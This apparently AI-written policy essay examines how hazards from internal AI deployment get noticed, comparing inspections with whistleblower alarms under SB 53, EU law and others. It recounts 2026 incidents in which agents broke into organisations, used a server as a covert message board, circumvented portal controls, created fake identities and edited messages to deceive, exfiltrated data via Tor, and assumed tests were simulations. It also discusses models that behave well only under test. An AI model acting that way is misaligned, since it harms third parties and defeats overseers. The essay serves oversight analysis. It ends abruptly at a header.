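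Risky internal deployment has no customers, and often no victims until something breaks. California receives summaries of some of these risks, but the developers write the summaries. Bollinger and colleagues report that in December 2025 AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent deleted and rebuilt a live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Customers could notice the outage, but only staff could have known beforehand that the agent was able to delete the system. Bollinger and colleagues also warn that people check agents' work less carefully as the agents prove useful, so staff may gradually stop looking for a hazard that only they can see.

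Employees who test a model during training are the first to learn what it can do, provided they test for the right thing. Judging whether the model's advice would help someone build a weapon can require secret knowledge that the company's staff don't have. A government inspector with that knowledge, and with permission to train the model further, might recognize a danger that the staff missed.

A model that behaves well only during tests is harder to catch, because the staff see good results and have no reason to worry. Someone would have to compare the tests with records of the model's ordinary work. If the model also behaved well whenever people were likely to read those records, the records might contain no sign of a problem until the model did harm.

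Stolen weights come last because copying a file leaves the original in place, and the thief has no reason to disclose the theft. The company's security staff might notice a very large transfer, but a thief can send the weights out in small pieces. If the weights took up one terabyte, sending ten gigabytes a day would take 100 days, and each day's traffic might look ordinary.

### Five cases from 2026

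In 2026, AI agents repeatedly broke into real organizations' systems, or tried to, during tests that were supposed to be harmless. According to the table's ranking, the affected organizations should have been able to notice these incidents. Delays below are counted from the first day of each incident.

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed first | When an authority or the public learned | Delay | Had the victim noticed? |
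|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, attacked by OpenAI's agents | July 11–13 | Hugging Face | Public July 16; OpenAI's role public July 21 | 5 days; 10 days | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | July 25–28 | The institute's security team | Institute July 28; public August 4 | 3 days; 10 days | A software maintainer refused the agent's code |
| Australian Medicare portal, entered by an OpenAI agent | June 18 | OpenAI, on August 11 | Government September 10; public September 24 | 84 days; 98 days | No |
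| Three organizations, entered by Anthropic's models | From April | Anthropic, on July 23–24 | Public July 30 | Three to four months for the earliest | Two had not; third unknown |
| Three companies, entered by Google's Gemini | May | Unknown | September | Three to five months | Unknown |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems without help from any developer. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring software uses language models to pick out real threats from security data, and a combination of several signals revealed the attack. Staff then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, a task that would usually take days. They closed the hole, replaced the stolen credentials and told law enforcement. The attack had run over a weekend, and the company afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious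 one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the alert for this attack took longer.

Hugging Face couldn't tell the public whose model had carried out the attack. According to a later Hugging Face timeline quoted by Willison, the agents had worked from a computer hosted by another company. The commercial AI models that staff first tried using for the investigation refused to analyze the attack commands because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face therefore switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model. An AI regulator who read the July 16 post would have learned that an AI agent had attacked a company, but not which developer to inspect.

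OpenAI discovered its part in the attack on Hugging Face almost by accident. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its data. Two days later, an alert flagged agents tampering with OpenAI's internal systems. According to OpenAI's August technical report, this activity did not contribute to the attack. But while investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favorite detail. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone on July 19, the company might have taken much longer to connect itself to the attack.

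OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public account that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is a fair description of July 19, but the victim had already detected, stopped and publicly disclosed the attack by then.

### What OpenAI's staff saw beforehand

OpenAI's employees had three chances to notice the problem before any agent broke into Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet except for a server called Artifactory, which supplied them with software packages. They began leaving one another notes on it in May. The technical report gives these dates:

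- On about May 26, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced this to a cybersecurity test and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On July 5, after the agents had overloaded Artifactory, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and removed the agents' shared password, and testing resumed on July 7.

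By July 8, agents were on the internet again. The first sighting came 46 days before the attack, the second 14 days before, and the third six days before. OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize at the time that the message board existed or how much the agents' communication mattered.

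This supports the ranking, since nobody outside OpenAI could have seen the message board. But the ranking doesn't account for insiders misjudging what they see. The staff saw the activity, and some of them understood roughly what it was, but they didn't treat it as the beginning of something worse. Once the attack began, there was little time to correct the mistake, because the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

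### Victims who had not noticed

Anthropic's models broke into three organizations, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach did not know about the break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to break into a fictional company and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment.

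In the most serious incident, the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, and obtained passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The program ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, including one at a security company, whose credentials it then stole. In the last incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

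PyPI's automatic defenses removed the program, so an outsider had identified it as malicious, but this didn't lead anyone to Anthropic. The attacks were simple and relied on things like weak passwords. A firm with weak passwords probably has weak monitoring too, so the organizations easiest for an agent to enter may also be the least likely to raise an alarm.

The Medicare intrusion went unnoticed even though the portal's controls had repeatedly stopped the agent. OpenAI had given the agent a research question about public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent kept trying and "found a way around" those controls, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026), a Ukrainian news item. The agent reached statistics and the names of internal files, but apparently no patient records. According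 to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese said investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives dates that divide the 84-day delay into two parts. Apparently nobody knew about the intrusion for the first 54 days. OpenAI found it on August 11 while looking for misbehavior by its models, then took another 30 days to tell the government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the 30-day gap to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI sent the notice to a public mailbox for vulnerability reports, and Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, took five more days to tell the country's cyber-intelligence agency. OpenAI has since admitted to an official inquiry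 that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

A reporting deadline could have shortened only the second part of the delay. If OpenAI had faced a deadline like California's 15 days from discovery, the government would have heard by August 26, still 69 days after the breach. At Anthropic, even less of the delay came from reporting. The company told the victims within three days of identifying the incidents, but the earliest had by then gone undetected for at least 85 days. Anthropic reportedly gave European officials advance notice, but this can have come only a few days before its public disclosure, since the company had only just found out.

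The Gemini case is the least well documented. The same Ukrainian news item says that Google's model entered the systems of three real companies on its own during a cybersecurity test in May. Google reportedly confirmed this only in September, after a press report. It is unclear whether the three companies had noticed. The item also says that people regard this as the first known case of its kind, but that is wrong if Anthropic is right that its own earliest incidents were in April.

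### The UK institute's tests

In the fifth case, a government inspector was running the agents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents cybersecurity challenges 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. It allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of those runs went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations.

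Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. By subtraction, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These rates are poor guides to how the models would behave elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. Some prompts also contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules.

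In the worst run, the agent tried to slip malicious code into a publicly used software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only inside a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several cases had come close to it.

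Those two people noticed malicious code but, like Hugging Face, would have had trouble discovering that it came from an AI agent in a government test. AISI's security team found that out on July 28, when its monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped the tests within an hour. Stratfor's *AI Agents Demonstrate Unsanctioned Deceptive Activity* (2026) dates the public report to August 4.

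### Cases missing from the list

Among the organizations that agents broke into, four are known to have either noticed or missed the intrusion. Hugging Face, a technology company with AI-assisted monitoring, noticed. Services Australia and the two organizations that Anthropic reached did not. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that organizations able to notice an intrusion often don't.

Even one in four is probably too high, because a case that neither the victim nor the developer noticed can't appear in any list. Suppose AI agents break into 40 companies in a year. Victims notice a quarter of the break-ins, developers independently notice half, and everyone who notices goes public. Victims then notice 10 cases and developers notice 20, with five noticed by both, so 25 become known and 15 don't. Someone studying the 25 known cases would find that victims had noticed 40% of them, when the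 true figure for all break-ins is 25%.

The known cases are also connected. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and in response to that disclosure, though it calls the review proactive. By late July, OpenAI was also reviewing its models' wider activity, and its discovery of the Medicare breach in August was probably part of that work. Hugging Face's detection of the attack may therefore have led to the discovery of four other intrusions. If its monitoring had failed that weekend, the list of known incidents for 2026 might be much shorter, making the year look safer than it was.

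Other incidents may still come to light. OpenAI said in July that its models had used a few more outside accounts during other tests, and in September it disclosed six further cases of misbehavior by its agents, according to ITPro. AISI is auditing its earlier tests for similar behavior that it may have missed.

All five cases in the table are intrusions or attempted intrusions. None involves stolen weights, a capability that a developer overlooked, or a model that hid its behavior from testers. Those things may not have happened in 2026, but they are the hazards that people would be least likely to notice, so their absence from the table is weak evidence that they are rare.

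### How much the first step matters

This example uses invented numbers to show how visibility affects the choice between alarms and inspection. Suppose one hazard has an 80% chance of being visible to somebody who could report it, and another has a 5% chance. Anyone who sees either hazard reports it half the time, and the regulator acts on half of the reports. An inspectorate also examines a random 10% of all projects and recognizes half of the hazards there.

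| | Easily seen hazard | Hidden hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sees it | 80% | 5% |
| That person reports it | 50% | 50% |
| The regulator acts | 50% | 50% |
| **Caught through an alarm** | **20%** | **1.25%** |
| **Caught through inspection** | **5%** | **5%** |

Alarms catch easily seen hazards four times as often as inspection does, but hidden hazards only a quarter as often. The two methods do equally well when there is a 20% chance that somebody sees the hazard. A regulator using both would catch about 24% of easily seen hazards and 6% of hidden ones, assuming the methods work independently.

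Better protection for people who report, or a more active regulator, would help a great deal with the first hazard. If everyone who saw it reported it and the regulator always acted, alarms would catch 80%. The same reforms would raise the figure for the hidden hazard only to 5%, which the small inspectorate already achieves. Catching more than that requires making the hazard easier to see or inspecting more projects.

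The example slightly favors inspection, because it assumes that the regulator acts on everything its inspectors find but on only half of what others report. If it also acted on only half of its inspectors' findings, inspection would catch 2.5% of either hazard, which is still twice the share of the hidden hazard that alarms would catch.

### Inspectors can be blind too

A more serious objection is that inspectors may recognize fewer than half of the hidden hazards. If a company's own engineers can't see a danger, a visitor may do no better. If inspectors recognized only 10% of the hidden hazards in the projects they examine, they would catch 1% of all hidden hazards, slightly fewer than alarms do. In this example, inspection catches more hidden hazards than alarms only if inspectors recognize more than one in eight of those in the projects they examine.

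More frequent inspection would prevent only some missed hazards. If the inspectorate drew a fresh 10% of projects every quarter, it would have about a 34% chance of examining a given project at least once in a year. But if its methods could detect only half of the hazards, it would catch about 17% of all hazards that year, and never more than 50% however often it inspected.

Anthropic's case is the best evidence in the inspectors' favor. The intrusions from April were in the company's own transcripts, where anybody with access and a reason to look could have found them. Anthropic found all three incidents by the day after it started looking, in a review that covered 141,006 test runs. An inspector would have needed to search about as widely, because only six of those runs involved an intrusion. Someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of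 the six, and someone who read a random tenth of the runs, about a 47% chance.

The other cases are less encouraging. OpenAI's responders had the access an inspector would want, and on June 27 they knew that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, but they let the test continue. An inspector with no stake in the test's schedule might have stopped it, or might have accepted the engineers' view that it was harmless. Inspectors may also be allowed to examine only part of an incident. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organizations, to review only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded all three earlier warnings.

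AISI employs some of the best-qualified inspectors in any government, and it designed the tests and controlled the computers they ran on. Even so, AI agents in those tests acted against real people between July 25 and July 28 before anyone at the institute knew. General security monitoring raised the alert, because AISI had no system for watching the tests as they ran. AISI might have found out later if the agent hadn't used Tor. It says it is now building real-time monitoring that can flag or block such actions.

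Better monitoring would help less with models that change their behavior when inspected. Gasser and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models can sometimes recognize a test, so an inspector who sees a model behave well in a test can't be sure it will do so elsewhere. Even if past inspections caught most hazards, they may catch fewer in a model that is better at recognizing tests.

Models can also make the opposite mistake. Mythos 5 noted early in its run that uploading the program would be wrong if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. AISI can't yet say how far its agents believed they were in a fictional exercise. Bad behavior in a test might therefore mean that the model is dangerous, or only that it thought nobody could get hurt. Records of a model's ordinary work are easier to interpret than test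 results, because the people affected are real and the model has less reason to think otherwise. But a model that suspects inspectors will read those records could change its behavior there too.

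## Whether employees can and will report what they know

Weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders saw agents using an internal server as a message board. Nobody outside the company could have seen this activity. Fire-alarm oversight of such hazards depends on a few employees recognizing the danger and choosing to report it at some risk to themselves.

### One tester's decision

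In a case adapted from LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a tester at a Californian AI developer finds a three-week-old warning from a colleague. It shows that a new model, with a little jailbreaking, gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Her managers read the warning and released the model anyway. The company's published safety framework didn't promise to hold such a model back.

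An employee who knows a test result may not know why her managers acted as they did. They might have added a new filter that she hasn't heard about. Before she tells anyone, she needs to know whether the law protects someone in her job, whether it covers the kind of danger she wants to report, and who may receive the report. If she gets any of this wrong, the company may be free to fire or sue her.

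An employee who reports a danger could lose a lot of money. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put the median engineer's pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000, in equity. An employee from abroad may also lose the visa that depends on her job. An employee gets no payment for reporting the danger, only the chance that somebody will deal with it.

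Doubt about whether the law protects an employee raises her expected cost of reporting, even if the law turns out to be on her side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she has $600,000 of equity still to come and a 40% chance of being fired if she reports. If the law clearly covers her and she would recover the equity three times out of four, her expected loss is $60,000. If there is an even chance that the law covers her, it is $150,000. With no protection, it is $240,000. Resolving the doubt in her favor would therefore reduce her expected loss by $90,000, even if courts awarded equity to covered employees no more often than before.

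### When nobody has broken the law

Most American whistleblower protection covers reports of lawbreaking, and the managers in this example may not have broken any law. California's general statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, for example, bars employers in every industry from retaliating against an employee who has reasonable cause to believe she is disclosing a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. According to the text on FindLaw, she may tell a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. The statute doesn't protect disclosures to a newspaper, but it does protect her even if reporting violations is part of her job, which matters for safety testers.

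The tester can't use this statute unless she can name a rule that the release broke. She might still sue under judge-made law, which usually stops employers from firing people for reasons that offend a clearly established public policy. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, thinks this gives Californian AI employees significant rights. LawAI is less encouraging, because even a lawyer often can't predict how a court will apply the doctrine to particular facts. LawAI's objection matters more for the tester, because she needs to know whether she is protected before she speaks.

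Employees who report a lawful danger have even less protection when the information is a trade secret. Section 1102.5 doesn't apply when an employer acts against someone for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets, and an unpublished test result could well be one. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so it doesn't cover an employee who reports a lawful danger.

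Other laws do protect employees who report dangerous but legal activity. Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that her employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. New York's general law has a similar standard, and federal laws for railroads and other industries protect people who report hazards whether or not anyone has broken a rule.

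### What SB 53 adds

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, protects some reports of lawful dangers. It also requires developers to report incidents and large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so an employee who reports a breach of those duties is reporting a violation of law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that section 1102.5 therefore protects every employee who reports such a breach, not only safety staff. If the framework in the example had promised to withhold a model with this ability, a programmer or an accountant could have reported the broken promise with the same protection.

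Only a "covered employee" can report a danger that breaks no law. The California Legislature defined the term as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks most staff whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify. Security engineers might also qualify, because the Labor Code's definition of a critical safety incident includes a theft of model weights that causes only a loss of property. But a court could read "covered employee" to mean only the few people assigned to catastrophic risks.

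Under SB 53, the covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage in one incident so, as LawAI notes, a risk of 49 deaths doesn't count. Neither does a risk of hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents, or of a cyberattack that a human directs the model to carry out. Expert help with conventional explosives isn't on the list of dangers either.

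The San Francisco Public Press reported that employees mostly get this protection only after somebody has been hurt, but that seems to confuse two definitions. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm, but that definition determines which employees are covered. Those employees may report a catastrophic risk, which by definition need not have caused harm yet. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, also overstates the requirement when she says an employee must be able to prove how much damage would follow. The law requires reasonable cause to believe, not proof. Still, if reporters and advocates misread the statute, a frightened employee without a lawyer may too.

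SB 53 protects the tester in the example fairly well. Testing models for such dangers is her job, biological weapons are on the list, and an epidemic could easily kill more than 50 people. Her colleague's test result gives her reasonable cause. She could tell California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. She couldn't safely tell a journalist, or a university scientist who might be better able to judge the result. A programmer on another team who came across the same warning would probably have no protection, since the release broke no law.

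A large developer must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. It must send monthly updates on its investigation to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, leaving out anyone accused in the report. The tester could use this channel with only a good-faith belief, but would need "reasonable cause", a stricter standard, to be protected from retaliation. LawAI describes how someone who meets only the first standard could use the channel exactly as the law intends, be identified and fired by the company, and have no claim under SB 53.

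It may not be hard for the company to work out which employee made a report. If only ten people knew about the test result, it has to consider only those ten, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid it to try to identify her. Reports to the Attorney General are exempt from the public records law, but LawAI found no requirement that the state's channel offer anonymity or confidentiality.

If the company retaliates, the procedure favors the employee. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's action. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether refusing it would frighten other employees. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers.

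However, the civil penalty for retaliation is only $10,000, or 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. The employee receives the penalty, which would replace about two weeks of the equity in the Anthropic example. Damages from a lawsuit could be much larger, but Luskin complains that SB 53 doesn't spell out back pay or compensatory damages. Ganz and Koch think existing case law makes it likely, but not certain, that an employee could recover lost equity, and they want any new law to mention equity explicitly.

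### Outside evaluators lost their protection

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and company officers as well as employees. According to the San Francisco Public Press, legislators replaced dozens of lines between September 2 and September 5, 2025, and the final version covers only employees in safety roles. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he couldn't recall the details of the late changes. Legislators also broadened the bill in one respect. They halved the harm threshold, which was more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in the draft that LawAI examined.

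In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch most regret the loss of protection for outside evaluation organizations, which they consider best placed to oversee models. These evaluators see unreleased models and don't have stock options in the developer, but they usually sign non-disclosure agreements. If a developer ignores an evaluator's warning, the agreement can bar the evaluator from taking it to the company's board, a regulator or the public. SB 53 invalidates such terms only where they silence covered employees.

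Suppose the tester in the example worked for an outside firm. The developer could end the firm's contract the day after she reported to the Attorney General, and neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 would give her or the firm a claim for retaliation. The firm's managers know this and may discourage her from reporting for fear of losing the next contract. A contractor who works full-time for one developer for years might persuade a court that she is an employee, but a visiting evaluator would be very unlikely to.

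The embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept in September 2026 could be in the same position. Unless lawmakers restore the deleted protection, whether embedded evaluators can warn a government will depend largely on what developers agree to put in their contracts.

### Europe and Congress

The European Union protects more kinds of people but still ties protection to a breach of law. Its Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers employees, contractors, people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, and former staff. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach of EU law in one of the listed fields. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that Act, with effect from August 2026. A whistleblower may go to the public if the public interest is in imminent danger or if the authorities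 fail to act in time. Ganz and Koch cite with approval the directive's deadlines, which require the body that receives a report to acknowledge it within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months.

For the most capable models, the requirement that employees report a breach of the law is less of an obstacle in the EU than in California. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, so managers who ignore a serious warning about biological weapons have probably broken the Act. The EU has thus made illegal many dangers that are legal in the United States, where a tester who reports them is unprotected.

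The AI Office opened an online tool for whistleblowers in November 2025, months before their protection began. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might use it if they can't find an expert official at home. That could be risky. SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General and to a "federal authority", which doesn't naturally describe an office in Brussels. Section 1102.5 covers reports to "a government or law enforcement agency" but doesn't specify which country's, so a Californian who reported a violation of California law to the AI Office might have to argue in court that it counts. The directive works through the employment laws of EU countries and would be hard to enforce against an employer in San Francisco. An American who used the tool would therefore rely mainly on anonymity.

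Senator Charles Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in Congress in May 2025. Luskin describes it as a bipartisan bill that covers current and former employees and independent contractors, sets no minimum for deaths or dollar losses, and doesn't require them to prove that anybody broke the law. As introduced, it covers a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI, which fits the ignored warning almost exactly. It would also override agreements that force employees into private arbitration, which SB 53 permits. The bill had not become law when Luskin wrote in October 2025, and in July 2026 Ganz and Koch were still asking legislators to close several of the gaps it addresses.

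The table runs the ignored warning through each law, assuming that the release broke no American law.

| Law | The developer's own safety tester | A programmer on another team | A tester from an outside firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's section 1102.5 | No | No | No |
| SB 53 | Yes | Probably not | No |
| New York's general law | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| EU directive with the AI Act | Probably, if she works in the EU | Probably, if she works in the EU | Probably, if she works in the EU |
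| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she counts as an independent contractor |

### What fraud investigations show

Advocates of whistleblower laws often cite evidence about fraud. Ganz and Koch write that whistleblower protections in other industries uncover 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. They cite a 2018 law article, and the figures apparently come from surveys by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body. The surveys show that tips matter in detecting fraud, but they don't measure the effect of whistleblower laws.

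ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) surveyed fraud examiners online about the largest workplace fraud each had investigated since January 2024. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402. A tip revealed the fraud in 43% of these cases, an internal audit in 15% and a management review in 13%. Tips revealed a similar share in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022* (2022), at 42% of 2,110 cases.

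However, only 55% of the tips in 2026 came from employees. Customers sent 21% and vendors 11%. Employee tips therefore revealed about 24% of the frauds (0.43 × 0.55), or up to 30% if all the anonymous tips came from employees. These percentages cover only frauds that were discovered. If half of all frauds are never discovered, employee tips reveal closer to 12% of the total.

Most importantly, ACFE counts only frauds that people commit against the organization they work for, so reporting one helps the employer. The tester who reports an ignored warning is accusing her employer, so she can expect a worse reception.

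*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010), is a better comparison because it covers cases where the company itself was accused. They studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who had revealed each one. Employees had revealed about 17%, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission had. But no single group dominated, and journalists and industry regulators also revealed a substantial share. In most cases where the economists could trace the employee, that person had been fired, had quit under pressure or had ended up with a different job.

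Employees also tend to report late. In the ACFE survey, frauds revealed by a tip had typically lasted 12 months. The median fraud lasted 11 months at organizations with a hotline or another formal way to report, and 17 months at those without one. The median losses were $100,000 and $150,000. Hotlines may explain part of the difference, but careful organizations are more likely both to have one and to catch fraud in other ways. Even 11 months would be far too long for a problem to go undetected in a model that can help make a pathogen.

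AI risk is also harder to report than fraud because the evidence is more open to dispute. Most people in an accounts department would recognize an invoice for goods that never arrived as good evidence of a crime, but a test result is evidence of a possible future harm, and equally competent colleagues may disagree about how likely that harm is. OpenAI's on-call staff knew on June 27 what the agents were doing with the server and advised letting the test continue. Whistleblower protection would have made a difference only if someone on the team had disagreed strongly enough to go to someone with more authority.

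### Paying people to report

Dyck, Morse and Zingales also found evidence that rewards encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers, usually 15% to 30%. These rewards are most often available in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries, though health care may differ in other respects, such as how many employees see the billing records.

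In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) used confidential records of cases under the same Act. Stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits, and the government joined a larger percentage of them, which suggests that the extra cases weren't mostly worthless. In *The Incentives Matrix*, Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel (2010) tested rewards on a panel of over 2,000 employees using hypothetical cases. In some cases, offering money made people less willing to report, apparently because it weakened their moral reason to do so. An employee who fears a mass-casualty attack probably already has a moral reason to report.

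Whistleblower rewards are also hard to apply to AI because there may be little or no money to share. If a danger is lawful, the company owes no fine. SB 53 offers no reward, and its largest penalty for one violation is $1 million. A 30% share of that would be $300,000, roughly one year of a well-paid engineer's equity. Lawmakers who wanted to offer a reward would have to raise the fines or pay from public funds. Guaranteeing that employees keep the equity they already have would probably be cheaper.

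### What has happened at AI companies

Equity can keep people quiet, as OpenAI showed. In 2024, news broke that it had made departing employees choose between signing a broad agreement and giving up their vested equity. The agreement would have barred them from criticizing the company for life, even on the basis of public facts. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee that signers also couldn't tell anybody they had signed it. OpenAI apologized and promised to remove the terms from future contracts.

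In June 2024, Saunders and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They asked companies to stop using such agreements and to let staff raise concerns anonymously. SB 53 now requires part of what they asked for, but it doesn't specify whether someone who has left counts as a covered employee. This omission is unfortunate because people who have resigned have less to lose by speaking.

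The public knows less about how reporting works inside the companies now. The summer 2025 *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that of the developers it graded, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Koch's organization, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is campaigning for the others to publish theirs. Applicants could then check, before taking a job, whether reports go to the board or to company lawyers, whose duty is to the company.

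The incidents of 2026 offer little evidence that insiders report problems to outsiders. Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used official statements or notices to disclose four of the five cases discussed earlier. Google reportedly confirmed the fifth after a press report, whose source may have been an insider. No public account describes an employee telling a regulator about any of the cases, though employees may have done so confidentially. California's Attorney General must publish the first annual summary of reports from covered employees in January 2027, which should at least show whether there have been any.

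Some insiders stay silent because they expect nothing to happen. Ganz and Koch report a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative in which every respondent from a frontier developer was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They don't give the number of respondents, and people who answer a whistleblowing charity's survey may be unusually distrustful. But an employee with this view has little reason to accept even a small risk. If she thinks there is a 2% chance that officials will act, reporting may not seem worth the risk even under a law that halves her expected loss.

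The personal consequences of speaking out vary. Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its Ethical AI team, after she protested a colleague's dismissal, and she later said she had been terrified that she would never work in technology again. Some Meta whistleblowers spent years unemployed. But the San Francisco Public Press found that the AI insiders who testified to Congress or signed the 2024 letter have continued their careers. They are well known and have scarce skills, so their experience may not reassure a junior tester on a work visa.

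### Would broader protection invite leaks and weak claims?

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, defends the narrow version. He argues that if too many people have protection, more of them will use it unfairly against companies, and he takes developers' fears about trade secrets seriously. LawAI gives the strongest example: if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's weights by hiring one employee who had access to them. A public warning about a dangerous ability could also show criminals how to reproduce it.

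These are good reasons to limit who may receive a report, but weaker reasons to limit who may make one. SB 53 already protects only disclosures to officials and to certain people inside the company, and a contractor who writes to the Attorney General does not give a rival the weights. Officials can leak too, but the risk from each report is about the same whether a safety tester or a programmer wrote it, so excluding programmers would mainly deprive officials of what they could report.

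The concern about weak claims is more persuasive. A programmer who sees only part of a test result may misunderstand it, and a regulator with a small staff could waste weeks on the mistake. But the law already requires an employee to have reasonable cause for her belief, and a court could apply that standard to a programmer as easily as to a tester. Illinois and New York protect ordinary employees who report serious dangers. If such laws flood officials with worthless reports, opponents of a broader California law should be able to show it, but neither Gandhi nor the critics offer figures.

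The critics have interests of their own, and their criticisms aren't fully independent. Koch's organization exists to support whistleblowers, and Ganz has published both with it and through LawAI. Even so, Ganz and Koch advise American legislators against protecting public disclosure, which they say would be unprecedented in the United States, and concentrate on confidential reports to authorities. California could accept that limit, extend SB 53 to all employees, contractors and outside evaluators, and replace the threshold of 50 casualties with the "substantial and specific danger" standard that Illinois and New York already use. The ignored warning would then reach the Attorney General in confidence, no matter who at the company or the evaluation firm found it.

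## Whether a regulator can believe an alarm and act on it

Even if California protected everyone who might report the ignored warning about biological weapons, the Attorney General's staff would still have to decide whether to believe the report. They would have one person's account of a test result they had never seen. The company might reply that a new filter, which the staff also hadn't seen, had solved the problem.

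### When an overseer can learn from an alarm

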